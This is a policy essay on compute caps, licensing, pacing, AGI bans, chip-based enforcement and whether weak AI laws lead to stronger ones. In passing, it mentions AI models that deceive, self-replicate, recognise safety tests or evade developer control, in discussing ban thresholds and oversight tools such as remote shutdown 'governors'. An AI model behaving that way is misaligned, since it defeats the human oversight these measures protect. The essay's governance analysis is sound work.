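Officials cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so some critics of narrow regulation want governments to stop companies from building the most dangerous systems. They propose caps on computation, bans on AGI or on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and "pacing", which means controlling how soon companies develop more capable models. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar ban on long-term planning agents. These measures go well beyond narrow regulation, but they still need a workable definition, a way to catch violations and a way to deal with developers in other countries.

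### Aguirre's caps on computation

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects that the EU AI Act restricts the deployment of AGI in Europe but does not prevent its development. He proposes two hard limits. A total cap would forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 operations to produce, counting those used to train the model. A speed cap would forbid any system from running at more than 10^20 operations per second. A system running at the speed cap would perform 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

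The total cap therefore limits how long a model can run as well as how its developer trains it. Aguirre counts every computation that contributed to an output, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. Suppose a developer trains an agent with 9 × 10^26 operations. If the agent then ran at the speed cap with no human involvement, it would use up the remaining 10^26 in less than 12 days.

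This way of counting closes some gaps in the European one. When a large model is used to teach a small one, the large model's training compute counts toward the small model's total, and a system of many models counts as a whole.

The speed cap is high, though. At that speed, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could in principle produce about 120 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 100 tokens a second each. By comparison, only about 1,200 agents used the message board behind the Hugging Face attack. Aguirre designed the caps to prevent superintelligence, and he accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless it is quite low.

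### Liability and licences below the caps

For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability and licensing. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and expert-level intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could also order a company to stop training or running a dangerous system.

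A developer could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by staying at a tenth of each cap or less. It could also submit a safety case showing that its system is weak, narrow, unable to do much without humans, or reliably controllable. Personal liability partly fixes the problem that a company cannot pay more than it owns, because the threat of prison does not depend on the company's assets.

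Aguirre would eventually add the following licensing tiers.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limited risk, plus a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
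| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Many current agents arguably belong in the tier for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as strongly general and OpenAI's o3, now an old model, as strongly intelligent, and developers have since built agents that work through long tasks on their own. These developers would need approval before training, so officials would have to decide without a finished model to test, which is the usual difficulty with training licences.

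The boundary between two strengths and three is also hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His definition counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. That stops a developer from training a model under the lighter rules and adding autonomy later, but officials have to decide what counts as easy.

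### Four ways to pace development

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In response, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options that the United States could adopt alone. They describe the options as tentative.

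- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies spend, for example, at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research. Auditors inside the companies check the shares. The companies publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so that they gain little by disguising other work as safety.
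- **Older models for AI research.** A company may automate its AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest measure and move towards the risk limit, with either the compute shares or the rule on older models as an intermediate step. They consider the risk limit the best of the four if officials carry it out well, because it rewards a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method. But they admit it is the most vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials, because estimates of risk are subjective.

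The example shares of 70% and 25% leave 5% of a company's computing power for everything else. A company that would otherwise have spent half on better models would have to cut that work tenfold. But if its total computing power doubled every year, 5% would equal the original amount after 3.3 years. Lifland and colleagues therefore want officials to measure how capable models are and adjust the shares. The limit of 1% risk per month makes sense only for a short period, because a steady 1% monthly risk adds up to 11% over a year and 30% over three years.

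The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only companies that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example into running existing models and building new applications.

Lifland and colleagues say that the US government could already require pacing with little setup time. A reader's comment on their AI Futures Project blog post disputes whether existing law allows this. No existing statute mentions compute shares, frontier training runs or capability caps, so the government would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that the emergency powers do not authorise peacetime tariffs. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a statute,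 but pacing would then take as long to introduce as other legislation.

### What a ban would prohibit

A ban needs a more precise definition than a disclosure rule does, because a company whose system falls under it faces a much greater penalty. Some campaigners would define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a LessWrong post, objects that a rule defined by its outcome cannot apply until the outcome has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. This is the timing premise in an extreme form. A court could try to judge in advance whether an AI could lead to extinction, but such a vague definition would give companies ample room to argue.

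The lawyer recommends following nuclear agreements, which set thresholds for measurable steps towards a weapon, such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that carries 500 kg for 300 km. A ban on AGI could similarly prohibit precursors, such as the ability to replicate without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. The lawyer expects that without such thresholds, legislators will fall back on compute caps and companies' lawyers will find ways around them.

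The nuclear comparison also shows why it is difficult to set a threshold for AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and 8 kg of it is no more dangerous this year than last year. (Strictly, 8 kg is the amount whose diversion inspectors try to detect, and the missile figure comes from export rules, so neither is a ban in itself.) No one can measure a tendency to deceive so directly. A threshold for deception would depend on the same tests that a deceptive model might recognise, so it runs into the premise about information. Computation is nearly as easy to measure as plutonium, but developers keep finding ways to do more with a given amount. A legislature therefore has to choose between a threshold that officials can check and one based on the danger itself.

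Bans on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, have a similar problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) asks whether such a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a company's training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica, who says he is cautious about new regulation, does not see what a ban would prohibit unless that question has a clear answer. A ban that covered both agents would stop much of the ordinary work at a frontier company, while one that covered neither would let a company automate its research one step at a time without breaking the law.

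The rule on older models avoids part of this question, because it is easier to check when a model finished training than whether an improvement is recursive. But officials would have to specify which later adjustments to a model restart the nine months, and auditors would have to distinguish AI research from other programming. Lorica doubts a related proposal that would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for internal research. Public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to the company's training systems.

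### What a fixed cap permits each year

A compute cap becomes less effective over time, as a compute threshold does. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that a cap would not be useful for very long if the same held for the most capable systems. The next table assumes that the computation needed for language models falls by a factor of three each year, and uses Heim and Koessler's figure that computing prices halve every 2.1 years.

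| Years after 2024 | Operations originally needed to match the best model under a 10^27 cap | Cap needed to keep the original limit on ability | Cost of training a model with the original ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 | $700 million |
| 1 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | $170 million |
| 2 | 9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | $40 million |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $2.3 million |

If the government leaves the cap alone, then after four years it permits models that would once have needed 81 times as much computation. If it lowers the cap to compensate, it has to watch for training runs that cost $2.3 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. Aguirre expects that controls on hardware would gradually extend to smaller clusters and perhaps single chips.

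Caps might slow this erosion, since researchers need computation to find and test better methods. But erosion damages a cap more than a reporting threshold aimed at the newest models. Regulators can raise the threshold as those models grow, while a cap meant to prevent a particular ability fails as soon as anyone can achieve that ability within its limit.

The growing use of inference compute makes enforcement less predictable. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that its effects depend on whether developers use it mainly to serve customers or to train further models in-house. If they use it mainly for customers, Ord expects less need for power-intensive data centres, which are the easiest for inspectors to find. He also expects openly released weights to matter somewhat less, presumably because people who download them would need a lot of computing power to get the best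 results.

### Developers in other countries

A US law cannot make a Chinese company stop developing advanced AI. If American developers pause and foreign ones continue, the same dangerous system may appear a little later from a company that no American official supervises. An opinion piece in Mint presents the argument that a pause could not last because the United States and China are each desperately afraid of falling behind. Aguirre accepts that a company can generally escape a local ban by moving, so he treats prohibitions mainly as a matter for international agreement.

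This premise is a stronger objection to bans than to narrow rules. Foreign rivals gain almost nothing from being exempt from a law that makes companies publish a safety framework, because complying takes some staff time. But if a law makes a company stop training, the company may lose its lead to those rivals.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing AI development in the United States would also slow it in China. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, and they could steal American methods. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

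Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind when American ones pause for a year, and can advance only half as fast without newer American models to copy. They would catch up with the paused models after six months, because they could still copy those, and then make three months' worth of progress in the next six. The American companies would end the pause three months behind, rather than the six months behind they would be if copying made no difference. Dependence on copying would therefore reduce the lead Chinese developers gain from a long pause, but not eliminate it. A pause of less than six months would leave the American companies ahead either way.

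### Control through the chip supply

The better reply to the reach premise is that a government that could set conditions for a few hardware suppliers would affect developers in almost every country. Aguirre notes that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. A few firms, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design the hardware.

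Chips can also carry their own controls. Aguirre would require large clusters to obtain regular permission from a remote "governor", which could stop them by withholding permission. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, and to show roughly where they are. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the sender. These controls would enforce a cap without a lawsuit or a fine, so much of the premise about penalties doesn't apply to them. Similar features already protect mobile phones fairly well, but a government trying to bypass the controls on its own chips has far more time and money than a phone thief.

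Under Aguirre's plan, the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its members would report their use of computation and deny the best hardware to countries that did not join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes using access to hardware as an incentive, by barring countries from importing advanced chips unless an international body has certified their rules for frontier AI.

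The incentive weakens as China learns to make its own chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, while China tried to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has leverage, but every new restriction gives China another reason to do without American chips.

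The United States also currently uses its leverage for a different purpose, to keep China behind. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. These limits would encourage China to accept a cap only if it expected better chips in return.

### The talks between the United States and China

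Rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Aguirre's plan requires the United States and China to decide separately that building superintelligence is against their own interests, and then to use a treaty to make sure neither cheats. He does not claim that great powers can easily be forced to give up something they badly want.

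Their talks are still far from such a treaty. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and said the countries would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large companies to report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*). Even the reporting channel would therefore depend on narrow regulation.

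On 19 November, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He met President Xi Jinping later that day. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

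None of these agreements limits the training of more capable models. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip restrictions as a test of the fragile détente.

A compute cap would at least be easier to verify than the promise about military decisions. An inspector can find a very large data centre and, if it has suitable chips, measure what it does. It is much harder to check from outside whether an officer considered a target or merely clicked to approve it. The main obstacle to a cap is therefore political, although verification will get harder as dangerous training runs become smaller.

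### What bans would cost

Any delay also postpones the benefits of better AI, such as faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, as IFP emphasises. How many of these benefits a ban would postpone depends on which systems it still allows. Aguirre would allow specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and expects them to provide most of what people want from AI. The compute shares proposed by Lifland and colleagues might even make existing models cheaper in the short term, because companies would have to devote most of their computing power to serving customers. The restrictions would delay discoveries that need more capable general systems, and nobody can identify those discoveries in advance.

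Bans also concentrate power. Whoever can refuse permission to compute can punish a critic or favour a friend, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly officials can act without a published standard. Aguirre acknowledges that his plan resembles nationalising a country's computing, though he considers that safer than a merger between governments and the companies that own the most powerful models. Several governors could share control of the chips, so that none could shut down a cluster alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers moving the largest training runs into one joint project of the United States and its allies. That would make a cap easier to enforce but give a small group of governments control over the most capable models.

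Monitoring would be modest at first. Aguirre says inspectors would need only basic measurements from a few large data centres, without access to a company's data or models. But once a dangerous training run costs $2.3 million, keeping the same limit on ability would require checks on universities, small companies and perhaps private individuals. A strict cap is therefore most acceptable as a temporary measure to give researchers a few years to learn to make powerful systems safe. If they fail, governments would have to either accept the danger or greatly expand surveillance.

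### Which objections are about narrowness

Two of the premises against narrow regulation describe faults that stronger laws can avoid. A limit on training applies before a model exists, so it can take effect early enough. It also does not depend on an official reading a report and deciding what to do. But a licence could offer both advantages without capping computation, and so could a disclosure law that covered training and gave officials the power to halt it.

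The objection about weak penalties is mostly about how much legislators are willing to impose, since either a narrow law or a ban can carry a large or small fine. The lawyer on LessWrong expects an AGI ban to follow the EU AI Act's model and rely on fines that companies treat as a business expense.

The other objections apply to regulation of any strength. Every law must specify when it applies, and compute caps do this with the same measure of computation that critics consider unreliable in California's and Europe's laws. A limit on risk depends on the same imperfect tests as a safety report. A national ban reaches no further than a national disclosure rule, unless the government also controls the supply of chips.

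A critic who rejects narrow rules because compute is a poor proxy, tests are unreliable or the rules wouldn't bind China must answer the same objections when proposing a compute cap. Mistakes also have worse consequences under a ban. A reporting threshold set too low makes some harmless companies fill in forms, while a cap set too low takes away their right to build their product. A cap set too high allows the system it was meant to prevent.

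## Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

A compute cap or a training licence needs legislators willing to pass it, officials able to run it and a way to know who is training what. Narrow rules might provide some of these. Someone who thinks a disclosure law prevents nothing by itself can still support one because it prepares a government to do more. This conflicts with the seventh premise of the argument against narrow regulation, which is that narrow rules have no useful indirect effects.

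Some supporters of weak rules expect the rules to train officials and give them legal powers. Others expect the rules to reveal alarming behaviour while there is still time to react. Supporters also claim that a legislature that has passed one AI law will find it easier to pass the next.

### Preparing officials and legal powers

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a detailed case for building governments' capacity to regulate well later, while avoiding heavy rules for now because nobody can predict what the most advanced systems will do. It assumes that AI as significant as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that competent institutions take years to build. If both assumptions hold, a government that waits for clear danger will start too late.

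Reporting duties can require little work from companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. Officials would have learned to store sensitive test results securely and to recognise which ones to ask about. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

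Winter and Bullock emphasize hiring most. Because AI companies can pay many times a government salary, Winter and Bullock suggest better pay and a reserve of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They report that Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and they consider even the British budget far too small.

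In their view, governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparation, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. Whether it would depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of cutting the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $500 million, which is half the cost. For a $100 trillion disaster, close to a year of the world's economic output, the benefit is $50 billion. The argument for almost unlimited spending therefore works only for people who already take the largest disasters seriously.

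It also supports some narrow rules more than others. Requiring companies to report to a technically competent office builds skill in that office, while requiring them to publish a framework on their websites trains officials only if someone's job is to read it. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments can make good use of detailed confidential reports, and recommend that companies send them to the federal government.

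Some argue against heavy early rules partly on the grounds that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. But light rules can be just as hard to change. A legislature that sets up an office to receive reports may still have only that office ten years later.

### Bringing danger to light

If companies must publish test results and are barred from punishing employees who raise concerns, the public is more likely to hear of frightening AI behaviour before it causes a disaster. Voters may then demand stronger rules. This requires some luck, because a warning has to come early enough and somebody has to notice it.

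A warning of this kind came in 2026. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. But narrow regulation did little to reveal the attack, which both companies disclosed voluntarily. SB 53 helped only afterwards, by giving California's legislators a specific law to ask about at their August hearing.

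House Democratic committee leaders have since asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents directly to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Companies can legally ignore this request, but a federal reporting rule could make such reports compulsory.

### Small requests and large ones

The claim about precedent resembles the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, researchers asked Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly sign on their front lawn. About 76% agreed, compared with 17% of householders who had received no earlier request.

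Later experiments found much weaker effects. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of fifteen years of this research. They compared people who first received a small request with people who received only the large one, and looked at whether features of the experiments explained the differences in results. The average effect was small, and nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

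Even a large effect would be weak evidence about legislatures. The usual explanation for the effect is that people who agree to a small favour start to see themselves as helpful. A legislature has no such self-image, and its members change at elections. Lobbyists who ignored a minor bill may also organise against a major one, while the householders faced no organised opposition.

The legal version of the claim is more plausible. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) argues that rules for today's harms make it easier to regulate more advanced AI later, because legislators can amend an existing law instead of writing a new one. The existing law has definitions, a responsible agency and a record of how companies responded. However, an amendment still needs enough votes to pass, and companies that have adapted to the first law may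 oppose changes to it.

### Drugs and dietary supplements

American drug law is an example of weak rules becoming strong. A 1906 law penalised false labels but did not require companies to show that a medicine was safe. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

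The 1938 law was still fairly weak, since a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. But it gave Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, enough power to keep thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval.

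In both cases a disaster created the political will to pass stronger laws, but earlier rules affected what legislators could do. By 1937 the FDA had decades of experience with the old law's gaps, and a bill to replace that law had been before Congress since 1933. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, so a bill was ready when thalidomide became a scandal.

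Weak rules for dietary supplements did not lead to much stronger ones. A 1994 law lets companies sell most supplements without the FDA's approval and leaves the agency to prove that a product is unsafe. Weight-loss pills containing the herb ephedra were then linked to about 150 reported deaths. The FDA banned such products in 2004. Two years later, Congress made companies report serious harms within 15 business days, but it did not require them to prove that supplements are safe before selling them.

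A weak first law and a run of deaths are not enough to produce strong regulation. The supplement industry had millions of loyal customers who opposed stricter rules, while people who had never heard of thalidomide before 1961 had no reason to defend it. AI could resemble either case. Hundreds of millions of people use AI products and might resist losing them, but few would miss an unreleased research model.

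### How weak rules could do harm

A weak law may use up legislators' willingness to regulate. After passing one AI law, they can tell worried voters that the problem is solved, and campaigners may find fewer politicians willing to reopen the issue. This is usually called regulation fatigue. It is hard to detect because nobody records the bills that legislators decided not to write. Voters show little sign of it. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development.

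Campaigning for a weak law also takes time that could go to a stronger one. This matters little when no stronger bill is available. SB 53, for example, came a year after the veto of the stronger SB 1047, and an organisation that mainly wants a ban on superintelligence could endorse SB 53 with a few hours' work. A weak law does more harm when it becomes the model for laws elsewhere. New York dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from its act and brought the text closer to California's, so California's law may have made New York's weaker.

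The LessWrong post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes other dangers through short fictional scenes. In one, a safety researcher wants to keep looking for dangerous abilities in a new model, but her manager orders her to work only on satisfying a regulator, which will not approve the model until it better recognises people with features such as facial tattoos. In another, the United States shuts down its AI companies, researchers move to countries that care less about safety, and the danger returns within one to four years. In a third, a licensing law outlaws useful open models and doubles the profits of the largest companies.

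The post presents these as illustrations of what heavy regulation might do. A law that makes companies publish a framework would hardly drive researchers abroad. Wasted effort is a more realistic worry for weak rules, since a company could move its best safety staff from research to paperwork. The other scenes count against a weak law only if that law makes heavy regulation more likely. The objections that weak rules lead nowhere and that they lead to harmful strong ones therefore weaken each other.

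*ai regulation is unsafe*, another forum post, predicts that governments will protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense and calls regulation of misalignment politically unthinkable. The claim about misalignment is now hard to defend, since California's law names a model evading its developer's control and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover models pursuing unintended goals. The concern about small groups remains serious. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation against extinction risk had not thought much about how industry capture could undermine it.

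Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety worries to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The state laws limit this risk by placing their heaviest duties on the largest developers. The risk would grow if legislators added a licensing requirement to those laws that new companies could not afford.

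### From a veto to three state laws

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, before it passed SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their use was. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

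Psychologists have also found that people sometimes accept a modest request more readily after refusing a large one, which is the opposite of the foot-in-the-door effect. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look moderate in the same way. If so, campaigners who wanted even a weak law had a reason to ask for a strong one.

The later steps did not all point the same way.

| Date | Event | Compared with what came before |
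|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Stronger than existing law, weaker than SB 1047 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Later amendments bring it closer to California's law |
| Early 2026 | Utah's HB 286 fails | No change |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI Act of 2024 | Weaker |
| 2026 | Illinois adopts SB 315 | Stronger, because it adds audits |
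| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Broad promises, none legally enforceable |

The two setbacks followed federal pressure. In February the White House told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado's law, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, faced lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said it removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast.

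### The attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption is the power of federal law to override state law. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. They tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws.

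In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, the two representatives introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act's main requirements as audits and transparency reports.

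The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not yet released the full text.

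Whether a federal law sets a ceiling or a floor matters for precedent. Under a ceiling, a weak federal law would have replaced the state laws and prevented states from strengthening them. Under a floor, the same law lets Illinois keep its audits and California add duties. Winter and Bullock object to overriding state laws before Congress has chosen its own policy, because Congress passes so few bills that it probably would not fill the gap soon. Only 27 of its bills became law in 2023.

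### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the administration and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document contains four commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An external auditor will examine both. An independent committee of the company's board will review the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

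As written, these promises go beyond California's law, which doesn't require outside audits or specify how a company must monitor a model in training. They could also take effect sooner than the Illinois audits. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees aim to meet by the same date.

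The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump calls it self-policing. A company that breaks its promises could lose the administration's goodwill, and the FTC might argue that the company had deceived the public, but no law prevents a company from leaving. Regulation fatigue also seems most plausible here, because the president can offer the accord to Congress as a reason not to legislate. On the other hand, if the auditors do useful work, a later Congress could require audits of every large developer and would know roughly what they cost.

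### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes the Democrats' plans as a sharp change from the approach of the outgoing Republican majority, which mostly promoted AI development.

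These majorities can pass few laws alone. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats voting together would still need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) concludes that Congress can investigate, fund and delay, but probably cannot enact a different AI policy without the president's signature.

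Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reporting and kill switches might win enough Republican support, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter chip export controls. Congress could also put money for CAISI into a bill that the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Most of these are narrow rules or ways to build capacity. Wiblin expects that slowing development of the most capable models would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

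He urges people to draft good laws before that happens, because legislators will then act quickly and many will know little about AI. A state law can serve as one of those drafts. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, argues that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

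### Why the order of events proves little

If Congress passes a strong AI law in 2027, public alarm might have produced both that law and the weaker SB 53, so supporters of SB 53 could not credit it just because it came first. In a made-up example, 40 of 100 states have worried voters, and weak laws have no effect on later ones. Whether or not they passed a weak law first, half of the worried states eventually pass a strong one, as do a tenth of the other 60.

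| | States with a weak law | Of these, later pass a strong law | States without a weak law | Of these, later pass a strong law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried voters | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Unworried voters | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| All states | 42 | 17 (40%) | 58 | 9 (16%) |

States with a weak law are more than twice as likely to pass a strong one, even though the weak law made no difference, because states with more public concern pass more laws of both types. A real comparison would have to separate the effect of the first law from the effect of public concern, and three similar state laws, all recent, are too few to do that.

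Public concern about AI also has causes unrelated to safety laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Some voters were probably concerned about electricity bills rather than misaligned models.

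A better test is whether a later law uses something that an earlier one created. California's law clearly influenced New York's, which copied its definition of a critical safety incident, including the definition's weaknesses. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. If Congress adopts it, the reason may be the election or the summer's attacks rather than anything California did.

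The case for building capacity is less vulnerable to this problem, because it does not depend on a weak law causing a stronger one. Even if a stronger law passed because of a disaster or an election, trained officials would affect how well it worked. The thalidomide scandal prompted the stronger drug law of 1962, for example, but the FDA's earlier experience was still useful. An AI agency with no skilled staff, or one that had spent years filing reports nobody read, would help much less.
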